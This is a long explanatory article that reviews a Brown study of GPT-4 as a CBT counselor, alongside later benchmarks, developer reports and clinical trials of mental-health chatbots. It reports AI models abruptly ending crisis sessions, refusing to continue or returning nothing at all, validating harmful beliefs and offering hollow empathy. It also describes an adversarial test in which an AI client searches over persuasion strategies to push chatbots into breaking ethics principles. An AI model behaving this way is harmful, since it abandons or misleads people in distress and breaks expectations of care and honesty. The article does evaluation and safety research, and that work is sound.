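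Iftikhar and colleagues give no frequencies in the ethics paper. They write that something happened in "multiple sessions", "in many cases" or "at times". They use the word "systematically" in a research question about how to identify and categorize the risks, where it describes their own work, not the chatbots' behavior.

"Systematic" can also mean that a fault results from how a system works rather than by accident. Such a fault can still be rare if only an unusual message triggers it. With only one simulated session per client, the researchers can't tell whether a particular fault would recur.

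Iftikhar and colleagues report that the model repeatedly classed completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. In an appendix to the comparison paper, they print three clients' thoughts with the distortions that the human and the model each identified. GPT-4 didn't choose black-and-white thinking for any of the three, and the human counselor chose it once. Three examples are too few to refute the claim, which may also have come from the peer counselors' live sessions. But the public dataset has a field for the distortion in each session, so readers could check the claim against all 27.

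The 2024 preprint contains a count for one violation. Iftikhar and colleagues report that GPT-4 abruptly ended two of the 27 simulated sessions (7.4 percent), one with a client who brought up depression and self-harm and the other with a client struggling with addiction and isolation.

A percentage from so few sessions is very uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

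(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.074), n is the number of sessions (27), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.127 ± 0.107, so if the sessions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 23 percent. The middle of that range is higher than the observed rate because the formula allows for the chance that a small sample missed some cases.

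The clients had chosen one counseling platform and then agreed to publish their conversations, so they were not a random sample, and the interval doesn't account for that. People in the worst distress may have been less willing to share, which would make refusals look too rare. But someone who signs up for an hour of counseling probably has a more serious problem than a typical chatbot user asking about a bad day, which would make refusals look too common. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the figure can't be corrected.

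For someone in crisis, the refusal rate should be calculated among the clients who raised a subject that could lead GPT-4 to refuse, not among all 27, because most of them may never have raised one. If four did, the model turned away half of those who needed the most care; if ten did, it was a fifth. The preprint doesn't report how many did, but someone could find out by reading the public transcripts.

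The Brown Daily Herald reported that the chatbot "frequently" cut off patients in mid-crisis, such as when they discussed self-harm or domestic violence. Two sessions are too few to establish that this happened frequently. Neither session was about domestic violence, which the ethics paper mentions only as an example of a situation that calls for crisis skills.

The small sample also makes it hard to rule out faults. If a fault never appeared in 27 randomly chosen sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 11 percent. (A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of sessions.) For example, the psychologists don't mention religious bias in their printed comments, but that is weak evidence that GPT-4 was free of it.

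None of this weakens the claim that these things happen. Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist who was not on the research team, told Brown University that it had taken clinical experts and more than a year of work "to demonstrate these risks". Her phrase describes the result better than the headline does. A rare risk can also matter a great deal. If only one in 10,000 of the Therapist persona's 40 million conversations on Character.AI had ended like the refused session, that would be 4,000 conversations.

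### "Even when prompted"

Brown University reported that chatbots violate ethical standards "even when prompted to use evidence-based psychotherapy techniques". The study supports this well, because GPT-4 had a long prompt based on a CBT manual and still turned away a lonely client without naming a crisis line. One such session is enough to show that such a prompt doesn't guarantee ethical conduct. HealthDay reported that prompts alone are not enough to make AI systems safe for therapy, which is also fair if it refers to prompts like this one.

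The published results don't show whether prompting made a difference. To find that out, the researchers would have needed a control, such as a second set of sessions in which GPT-4 answered the same clients without any therapy instructions. If the unprompted model had refused six of the 27 clients, the prompt would seem to have prevented four refusals. If the unprompted model had refused none, the prompt might have caused the two refusals that occurred.

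The effect of the prompt probably differs from one violation to another. In the preprint, Iftikhar and colleagues attribute the refusals to "the LLM's regulations", apparently meaning the developer's safety rules, so GPT-4 might have refused the same clients without a therapy prompt. But its overly rigid use of CBT may be more the fault of the prompt than of the model. The prompt took the model through a CBT session in seven phases, and a model without those instructions could hardly have stuck to them.

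The prompt seems not to have changed GPT-4's tendency to write long replies. Iftikhar and colleagues note that the model wrote lengthy responses "despite being prompted to adopt a conversational style". Even in this case, a control would be useful, because the replies might have been even longer without that instruction.

The peer counselors compared prompts informally while revising them, but the published papers contain no counts of the faults under each version. Such counts could have provided some of the missing evidence. For example, a fall in refusals from the first prompt to the last would have suggested that better instructions help, although the counselors also changed models along the way.

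Iftikhar and colleagues anticipate the objection that the problems they report are "primarily a prompt issue". They reply that writing a better prompt requires knowledge of therapy and of language models, which many users don't have. That is a good answer for a user who copied a prompt from TikTok, but it is less convincing for a company that can pay clinicians and engineers to work on a prompt for months.

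The peer counselors had already tried something similar, which is a stronger answer to the objection. They knew the CBT method and revised the prompt many times. According to the preprint, a licensed therapist also evaluated the prompt. The faults remained, which suggests that a quick fix is unlikely, though it doesn't prove that no prompt could remove them.

HealthDay also reported that the prompts told the models to act as counselors in CBT or in dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a related treatment that teaches people to manage intense emotions. The ethics paper describes only CBT prompts. The mistake probably comes from the press release, where Iftikhar gave two examples of what a user might type, one for each therapy. The mistake makes the findings seem broader than they are, because the study was restricted to CBT, which Iftikhar and colleagues list as a limitation.

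The same HealthDay story undersells the study by ending with a notice that research presented at meetings is preliminary until a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. The notice makes sense for medical meetings, where researchers often present short summaries of unfinished work. But computer science conferences usually review and publish full papers, and this paper had been available for more than four months.

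### Chatbots compared with people

Under the headline "AI Therapist? It Falls Short", HealthDay reported that the chatbots fall short of professional ethics standards. Readers could easily take this to mean that they do worse than human counselors, which is a different claim, and some of the researchers' own statements encourage that reading. Iftikhar and colleagues contrast the chatbots with "most (good) human practitioners", who would challenge a client's harmful beliefs. The ethics paper includes no human sessions that could test the contrast.

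A list of violations is hard to interpret without a comparison. If three psychologists read 27 sessions by any counselor and listed the faults, they would probably find quite a lot.

The companion paper does have human sessions, and the psychologists found serious problems in those too. The table sets some of the problems that Iftikhar and colleagues describe in its two versions side by side:

| Situation | Human volunteers | GPT-4 |
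|---|---|---|
| The client needs more help than the counselor can give | Carried on without referring the client to a professional | Ended two sessions abruptly |
| The client mentions self-harm | One volunteer treated it as a common response to stress | Refused to continue |
| The client expresses a harmful belief | One volunteer agreed that relying on cannabis "makes sense" | Supported a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born |
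| Use of the CBT method | Sometimes wandered away from it | Often followed it too rigidly |

The volunteers and GPT-4 made nearly opposite mistakes in a crisis. The volunteers kept talking with clients they weren't trained to help, while GPT-4 rightly declined to continue but offered clients almost no other support. Neither paper can show which mistake is worse. A client might feel less alone with a volunteer who stays, but might also come away believing that self-harm is normal.

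In another human session, the volunteer used what a psychologist called "unscientific principles and outdated therapy concepts", including the "inner child", to encourage harmful thoughts. The ethics paper cites Standard 2.04, on relying on established knowledge, for GPT-4's rigid use of CBT, but a psychologist who did what the volunteer did would breach that standard more clearly.

Both kinds of counselor also agreed too readily with clients. In the comparison paper, Iftikhar and colleagues report that the model did this more often than the humans, but they give no counts. The preprint discusses about one clear case from each side, so it can't confirm the difference.

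The comparison favored the human volunteers, because clients who were unhappy with a session had little reason to publish it. The psychologists still found these failures. The volunteers' sessions also varied more in quality than the model's, and the preprint's two psychologists disagreed about which counselor was better overall. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that chatbots do better or worse than people.

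The researchers did not test licensed therapists in either paper. Sean Ransom, the clinical psychologist among the authors, told The Brown Daily Herald that people at immediate risk of harm need "well-trained, licensed people". That is a reasonable professional opinion, and the psychologists' comments show what they think a trained person should have done. Testing it would have required licensed therapists to counsel similar clients by text chat and other psychologists to judge those sessions in the same way.

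### Two OECD entries on harm

The OECD's monitor has two contradictory entries on the study. In *AI Chatbots Systematically Violate Mental Health Ethics, Study Finds*, the OECD writes that the violations "have caused psychological harm" and therefore classes them as an incident. It classes the other entry as a hazard and writes there that "no actual harm or incident is reported".

The hazard entry in the OECD's AI monitor is right. The incident entry's stated reason is that harms are "occurring and documented", but the study had no live clients and measured no outcomes. The OECD labels both texts as AI-generated and adds that they don't represent its official views. Even so, someone who uses the monitor to count AI incidents could count a study of simulated sessions as a case of injured patients.

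The wording of the news coverage makes it easy to think that the study observed chatbots advising patients. *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines* describes what happened "when users mentioned suicidal thoughts", and The Brown Daily Herald writes of "patients in mid-crisis". Ransom told the same newspaper about people from the Global South "who were given advice that was very Western-centric". No client received the advice in the simulated sessions, and only peer counselors received it in the self-counseling sessions.

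Some of the psychologists' comments also read like reports of harm. In the preprint, one comment on the refused session is "This session likely resulted in patient harm." The psychologists didn't know which transcripts were simulated, so it made sense for them to write as though a real client had read the reply. In the ethics paper, Iftikhar and colleagues print a more cautious comment beside this exchange, one that predicts what could happen "in a real setting".

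Only the peer counselors received the models' replies live. One of them, P9, described responses that were "more isolating, confusing" and led users to question their own reality. Such responses may have upset some of the counselors, but the researchers didn't measure how anyone felt before and after a session, and they don't report that anyone came to harm.

The lack of live clients equally prevents the study from showing that the chatbots are harmless.

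The clients in the original conversations did read what their human counselors wrote. They included the client whose volunteer normalized self-harm and the client in the "inner child" session, about which a psychologist wrote, "I fear that the client would have suffered harmful effects". The papers don't report what happened to either client. Both agreed afterwards to make their sessions public, so they may have thought the conversations had helped.

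## Do the findings hold for newer chatbots?

The Brown study's testing ended in October 2024, and its psychologists judged only GPT-4. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant by May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Other researchers have since tested newer models, but with different cases and instructions. Their results can show whether similar faults still occur, but not exactly how much has changed.

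Developers can fix some of the faults quickly. GPT-4's stock refusal to a lonely client was short and easy to recognize, and a developer can replace such a reply through training or an instruction in the system prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of GPT-5. In those seven weeks, the score for replies in difficult mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926, where 1 is perfect.

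Faults can also return. In its report on testing Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic wrote that some replies about suicide and self-harm had worsened and that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem.

Over-validation, long replies and a weak grasp of context will probably last longer. They affect every kind of conversation, and developers have reasons to keep some of the underlying behavior. Users like a friendly model and often want long answers when they ask about taxes or code.

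### Chinese and Australian ethics codes

The Brown researchers relied mostly on an American code. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested nine models against 106 principles from five Chinese legal and professional documents. They used GPT-4.1 to write requests in Chinese that each put pressure on one principle, and kept 1,058 after two experts scored them for realism and fit.

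Another model, Qwen3-32B, played the client and pressured the chatbot over as many as 15 replies. It had ten strategies, such as claiming urgency, calling the chatbot the only one it could trust, or starting with a small request and gradually asking for more.

To choose a strategy, the researchers' software rehearsed up to 20 continuations before each new message, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In each rehearsal the AI client tried a strategy, the chatbot answered, and Qwen3-32B, now acting as judge, rated the answer. Once the software had tried every strategy, it explored further from the one with the highest value of:

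average reward + 1.414 × √(ln(total visits) ÷ visits to this strategy)

The first part favors strategies that have brought the chatbot close to a violation, and the second favors those that the software has seldom tried. If a rehearsal produced a violation, the AI client used the strategy that had led there, with a newly written message. Only replies in the main conversation counted toward these results, shown here for six of the nine models:

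| Model | Violation in the first reply | Violation at any point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% |
| SoulChat (trained for mental health) | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| ChatCounselor (trained for mental health) | 66.7% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4.1 under the same procedure, which is good evidence of progress at OpenAI. But about three quarters of GPT-5.5's violations came after an acceptable first reply, so a test of only the first reply would have missed them.

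The right-hand column is weak evidence about ordinary use, because real clients don't rehearse 20 versions of each message. When the software chose strategies at random, the rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 55.7 to 31.0 percent. The simulated clients also pushed for something improper, while the clients in the Brown transcripts only wanted help.

Two experts checked 100 of the conversations and agreed on 92 percent of them (0.83 after correction for chance). The AI judge matched their final verdicts 87 percent of the time, and the experts rejected about 9 percent of the violations it flagged. That share is probably larger for a model that rarely fails, such as GPT-5.5, because there are fewer real violations to flag.

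The results suggest that the Brown findings don't depend entirely on American rules. The Chinese principles also cover harm, fair treatment, competence and referral. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a chatbot first helps a client think about a relationship and then, under pressure, recommends ending it. This resembles the Brown practitioners' complaint that chatbots impose solutions.

However, the Chinese documents also led Wang and colleagues to test duties that the Brown list omits. The seven models with downloadable weights most often broke the principles on consent, service arrangements and crisis management. The Brown list has no item for consent, but because the researchers group these three subjects together, consent may account for only a small part of the failures.

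Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *PsychEthicsBench*, tested 14 models with 1,377 multiple-choice and 2,612 open questions based on 392 principles from Australia's codes. A psychologist and a psychiatrist helped to design the questions, but GPT-5-mini graded the open answers, which the researchers list as a limitation. The general-purpose models they chose are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so this newer test is weak evidence about the leading chatbots of late 2026.

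These results show why counting refusals is a poor way to measure ethics. Llama3-8B refused 38 percent of the open questions and answered 60 percent ethically, while Qwen2.5-14B refused 18 percent and answered 85 percent ethically.

The instructions told the models to answer in the context of Australia, but nearly all of them mentioned American institutions, and some gave American suicide hotlines. The Brown psychologist P1 wanted the chatbot to offer 988, the US crisis line, which would not help a client in Sydney. A test that only checks whether a reply contains a phone number would miss a hotline for the wrong country.

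Training a model for mental health work can make its answers less ethical. Four of the five specialized models that Shen and colleagues tested gave fewer ethical answers than the general models they were built from. In the Chinese study, both specialized models did worse than most of the general ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test the general models those two were built from, so the training may not be the cause. The Brown study had left out specialized models. The specialized models in the other two studies were research models, and a company with clinicians and a larger budget might do better.

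American principles remain in use too. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores replies from 1 to 5 on each of the APA code's five general principles.

### What an AI-played client adds and loses

Wang and colleagues could observe a chatbot giving in because their AI client, unlike the replayed clients in the Brown simulations, could respond to what the chatbot wrote.

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe how they built such clients for the suicide-risk test discussed earlier. They wrote 100 profiles with different levels of risk, social isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. They recommend two conversations per profile, each with up to 30 turns, which gives a chatbot more than one chance to show the same fault.

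The researchers' first AI clients were unconvincing. They wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers then told them to match the language of their profile, and to leave if they didn't expect to get any more useful information. Many left, apparently in frustration.

Fifteen clinicians gave an early set of these clients an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*. In the later check, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians gave mixed ratings for realism and for how well the clients showed their intended level of risk.

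AI clients may be too cooperative. A participant in *MindEval* (2025), another test with AI-played patients, said the patient "often felt too easy to work with". Most of the hesitation and disagreement came from patients played by humans. An easy client makes a chatbot look better than it is, though the determined clients in the Chinese study probably have the opposite effect.

Safety training can also prevent a model from playing someone in danger. *MindEval* reports that the models playing patients either stayed consistently safe or refused to engage with unsafe content. In the six clinicians' study, the AI client refused the role in one of 90 conversations.

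Using a second AI to check for realism isn't reliable. In *PatientAct* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked several kinds of simulated client differently from human raters. Wang and colleagues used the same model as client and judge, so the same errors about distress could affect both roles.

Belli and colleagues left race out of their profiles because an AI playing a client might act out a stereotype. This was sensible, but it means their test can't show whether a chatbot treats people of different races differently.

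### Recognizing a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these crisis tests, with 25 models and 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the client's messages, which, as in the Brown simulations, don't change in response to the chatbot's replies. Most of the multi-turn conversations have only three client messages.

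Each conversation has its own list of things a good final reply should do, weighted by importance. AI drafted most of the lists, and clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. Three AI judges decided by majority whether a reply met each item. On a sample of 75 conversations, agreement among three clinicians was 0.64 after correction for chance, and agreement between the AI panel and the clinicians was 0.73.

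The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4 percent of the possible weight, and the median model earned 71.4 percent. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
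| Direct the client to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explain the limits of an AI | 8.3% | 84.6% |

In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as a particular crisis service. Most of these replies were still of some use. In a sample of 200 conversations, the model offered some way to reach human help in 94.5 percent and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 percent.

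The remaining 5.5 percent of the incomplete conversations, or about 2 percent of all those in which the model recognized the crisis, included no route to human help. This suggests that complete abandonment is now uncommon among these models, although the calculation excludes conversations in which the model missed the crisis. The rate isn't comparable with the two refusals in 27 Brown sessions, because the clients and the instructions were different.

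One model returned nothing in 7.5 percent of conversations. This happened in 34.2 percent of those in which the client became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute the empty responses to a safety filter reacting to the wrong signal. For the client, getting no response could be worse than GPT-4's refusal, which at least suggested talking to someone.

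The low score for explaining an AI's limits should be treated with caution. The prompt used to draft the lists added such an item for every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it, and the clinicians' agreement on these items was only 0.27.

Many of the omissions seem to come from how models rank replies rather than from a lack of ability. The researchers showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one of which met an item that the model had missed. For items that made up 85 percent of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the item when told what the item was, but didn't choose that reply as the better message when not told. Developers may therefore be able to improve these replies without waiting for more capable models, if they agree with the clinicians about what a good reply contains.

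### What developers report

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists compared the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, which the Brown psychologists judged. In 630 difficult cases about suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of ratings.

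A relative fall like this could mean that bad answers dropped from 40 in every 100 to about 19, or from 4 to about 2, so it doesn't show how many remain. In a separate automated test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the August version. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the remaining 9 percent isn't an estimate of failures in everyday use.

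In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, again without giving the underlying rates.

Anthropic published absolute figures for its Claude 4.5 models. The three models replied appropriately to 98.6 to 99.3 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk. In conversations with several turns, the figure was 86 percent for Opus 4.5 and 78 percent for Sonnet 4.5, up from 56 percent for the older Opus 4.1. The gap between single messages and conversations fits what Wang and colleagues found.

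Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations in which older versions had sometimes handled a user's distress badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 73 percent and Opus 4.1 in 36 percent.

These figures are encouraging, but the companies chose the cases and decided what counted as a good reply. Outside testers have partly confirmed the figures for one product, Claude. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signaled self-harm and kept doing so when they pushed back.

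Some of that help comes from outside the model. On Claude.ai, a separate program scans conversations for signs of risk and displays a banner with local helplines. A company that builds its own counseling app on the same model would have to add something similar. Belli and colleagues judge only the text of the replies, as the Brown psychologists did, so such a banner would not count in their test.

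### Agreement and length

Progress on over-validation is harder to judge. Anthropic had one model act out troubling scenarios with another. A third model graded the results, and people did some checks. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

They did much worse when they had to continue older conversations in which Claude may already have been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Anthropic had not selected only bad conversations, so Opus did not necessarily fail in the other 90 percent, but the company sees much room for improvement. It says that Haiku's training emphasized pushing back, which testers sometimes found excessive, and that it reduced this tendency in Opus. Therapists sometimes have to disagree with clients, and a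 company that wants a pleasant general assistant may not want its model to disagree as often.

Newer chatbots still write long replies. GPT-4 averaged 52 words per message in the Brown simulations. In DistressBench, the median reply across the models was 320 words, although those models had no instruction to write conversationally. The systems in *MindEval* averaged more than ten sentences per turn. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledged that some replies about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than desirable.

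Tests may even encourage long replies, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a list of requirements. In DistressBench, longer replies tended to score higher. The leading model's replies had a median length of 747 words, which the Brown psychologists might well have considered a lecture. A simple adjustment for length would move that model from first place to seventh.

### The 15 violations in later tests

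None of these evaluations used the Brown list, so the matches in the table are approximate. "No separate result" means none of the evaluations discussed here gives a figure for that fault.

| Violation | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid Methodological Adherence | No separate result | Unknown |
| Dismisses Lived Experience | American references in answers for Australia (Shen and colleagues) | Persists in small, older models |
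| Conversational Imbalances | Long replies in *MindEval* and DistressBench | Persists |
| Lacks Guided Self-Discovery | Part of a broader category on autonomy (Wang and colleagues) | Unknown |
| Validates Unhealthy Beliefs | Lower sycophancy scores, but few corrections in older chats (Anthropic) | Improved, but persists |
| Gaslighting | No separate result | Unknown |
| Deceptive Empathy | No separate result | Unknown |
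| Pseudo-Therapeutic Alliance | Score on emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% (OpenAI) | Improved in one company's test |
| Gender Bias | No separate result | Unknown |
| Cultural Bias | American references, but no direct test of Western values | Mostly unknown |
| Religious Bias | No separate result | Unknown |
| Knowledge Gaps | No separate result; requires users with different knowledge | Unknown |
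| Crisis Navigation | Better scores from developers, but incomplete help (Rein and colleagues) | Improved, but persists |
| Boundaries of Competence | Few explanations of an AI's limits (Rein and colleagues) | Persists |
| Abandonment | Few conversations without any route to help, but one model often silent (Rein and colleagues) | Uncommon, but persists |

The improvement in emotional reliance may not extend to very long conversations. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 sessions of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fail. They recorded emotional dependency in 10 sessions and excessive agreement in 15.

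Deceptive empathy could also become more common as scores improve. DistressBench rewards compassion, and VERA-MH rewards validating the client's experience, so a model trained to do well on those tests could easily produce more of the phrases, such as "I understand", that the Brown practitioners called deceptive.

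## What have studies with real users found that this design could not?

The Brown researchers kept people in distress away from untested chatbots, so their study could not show whether clients' depression would get better or worse, or whether clients would come to trust a chatbot, depend on it or stop using it. It also couldn't show whether a breach of professional ethics leads to harm, because that depends on how the client fares afterwards.

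### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot that a laboratory at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. Through advertisements on Meta's platforms, they recruited 210 adults who had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

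The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, gives the average changes:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 points |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 points |

A fall of five points or more is large enough to matter to a patient. Therabot's users improved by more than that on average, but people still on the waiting list improved about half as much. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51 percent reduction in depression symptoms, which is the change among Therabot's users alone. If both groups started with similar scores, the waiting list improved by about 27 percent.

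For anxiety, the difference between the groups was 0.84 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For worries about weight, it was 0.82 and then 0.63. Effects of about 0.8 count as large. But each diagnostic group had so few people that the true effect on anxiety at four weeks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.30.

Users also sent Therabot an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. Only seven of the 210 participants dropped out over the eight weeks. Users rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

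Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted the user if one needed correcting. This happened 13 times, for example when the chatbot had given medical advice. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. If all 106 users sent 260 messages and Therabot answered each one, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. This rate isn't comparable with the Brown findings, because a reply can be too long, or express an understanding that software doesn't have, without staff needing to contact the user.

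The trial has clear limits. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who answer an advertisement for a therapy chatbot probably like the idea of one. About 60 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and about 27 percent were receiving other treatment. The control group was on a waiting list, and any daily activity that made people feel looked after might have helped more than waiting. Heinz and colleagues call for later trials to give the control group something to do.

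### How a chatbot can help patients and still fail the Brown test

Therabot and the Brown team's GPT-4 counselor were different products, so neither result is much evidence of how the other product would have done. The Brown team gave GPT-4 only a prompt, while the Dartmouth team fine-tuned Therabot on dialogues that experts had selected and put more than 100,000 hours of human work into it. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

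The two teams also looked for different things. A trial compares averages, and an average can improve while a few people fare very badly. If GPT-4 had treated live clients, the 25 it didn't turn away might have felt better on the whole, and the average would have hidden the other two. Even if Therabot had harmed none of its 106 users, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 percent. Some of the faults the psychologists objected to may also do little damage, since a client can sit through a lecture and still learn a useful way to deal with worry.

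Nobody knows how the 15 safety cases would have ended if staff had not been watching, so the trial shows the effect of a chatbot supervised by a clinical team. Heinz led this trial, the most encouraging early one, but he told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health", which is close to the Brown team's view.

### Trials published in 2026

Later trials have been larger, and most have found smaller effects. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) gave a randomly chosen half of 1,964 Mexican women in distress free access to Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines a CBT chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. Over six months, the app improved an overall measure of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. The trial can't show how much of this came from the chatbot.

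Mindsurf had much lighter supervision than Therabot. Professionals review a sample of its conversations, and a separate AI system checks for signs of acute distress. Severe depression was 27 percent less common among women with the app than among the controls, and severe anxiety was 14 percent less common. This is fairly good evidence that a lightly supervised chatbot doesn't have to make people worse on balance. It doesn't rule out harm to a few women, because a larger number of recoveries would hide that harm in the totals.

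The Mexican trial measured outcomes, which the Brown study did not. To protect privacy, however, Angelucci and colleagues could not see what the women and the chatbot wrote to each other, whereas the Brown psychologists had transcripts.

The newest result comparable to Therabot's comes from *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. Kai draws on CBT and several other therapies, and licensed clinicians check conversations that its software flags as risky.

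After 12 weeks, Kai's users had done better on anxiety than either of the other groups. But their average score fell only from 7.22 to 6.31 on a 21-point scale, while it rose from 7.47 to 8.65 in group therapy and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Group therapy did no better than waiting, so Kai's advantage over it is less impressive than it sounds. Kai had no effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and about 36 percent of the students were missing from the follow-up three months later.

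The same lead researcher had published a trial of Kai in April, with 995 students and the same three groups. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* summarizes that trial. The April report and the later one are too similar to count as independent confirmation of each other.

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a more recent trial of a chatbot that gave advice on maternal health and was not built for therapy. Researchers gave 400 people who were pregnant or had a young baby either the chatbot or a children's book every month. After a year, the groups did not differ in anxiety or depression.

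All four trials measured depression with the PHQ-9 or the nearly identical PHQ-8, so their results can stand side by side:

| Chatbot | Compared with | Time | Advantage on depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 8 weeks | 3.7 points |
| Mindsurf | Waiting list | Up to 6 months | 1.5 to 1.6 points |
| Kai | Waiting list | 12 weeks | 1.9 points |
| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.7 points (uncertain) |
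| Maternal health chatbot | Children's books | 12 months | 0.2 points (could be zero) |

Angelucci and colleagues put Therabot's effect at 1.5 points, which doesn't match the averages in the National Elf Service review. The advantage is smallest where the control group received something. The products and participants also differed, so the comparison group may not fully explain the pattern, but it is a good reason to be careful with the Therabot figure.

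The pooled evidence is weaker still. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a November 2026 analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect, and under a stricter calculation the result was compatible with no effect. The effect on anxiety was 0.14, also compatible with no effect. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, few followed people for more than three months, and most reported little safety information.

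Many trials are too small to find an effect of that size. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

A trial needs about 360 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) makes a very useful comparison between a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot. But with 185 people in three groups, this pilot could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation.

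*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial in which a London health service offered a chatbot called Wysa to patients waiting for therapy. Only 76 people entered the trial, and the researchers lost touch with 30 of them. Depression changed by almost the same amount with Wysa as without it, but with so few people left, this result doesn't settle whether Wysa works.

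### Dropout and dependence

Most people in live use stop using a chatbot, which a replayed session can't show because the client can't leave. In the Mexican trial, 82 percent of the women with access used Mindsurf in the first week, 36 percent in the eighth and 10 percent in the twenty-sixth. Some may have left because of a bad reply, but many had probably learned what they needed, since the benefits lasted after most women had stopped and a further three months of access added nothing. The chatbot also didn't keep women away from human help, as those with the app were 35 percent more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month.

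These figures suggest that this app, at least, does not generally make people dependent. The Kai trial is harder to interpret. The loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, twice as long as the least lonely, and their anxiety improved more. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that the lonely students' greater use explains their greater benefit. They tested this idea only after the trial, and they acknowledge that reliance on AI could also discourage people from building relationships with other people. Two hours a week might be good treatment for a lonely student or the start of dependence, and a trial of a few months can't easily distinguish the two.

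In the maternal health trial, heavier users were more anxious. The chatbot may have made them more anxious, or anxious people may have asked it more questions. Random assignment doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because participants chose how much to write.

### Do users object to the same things as the practitioners?

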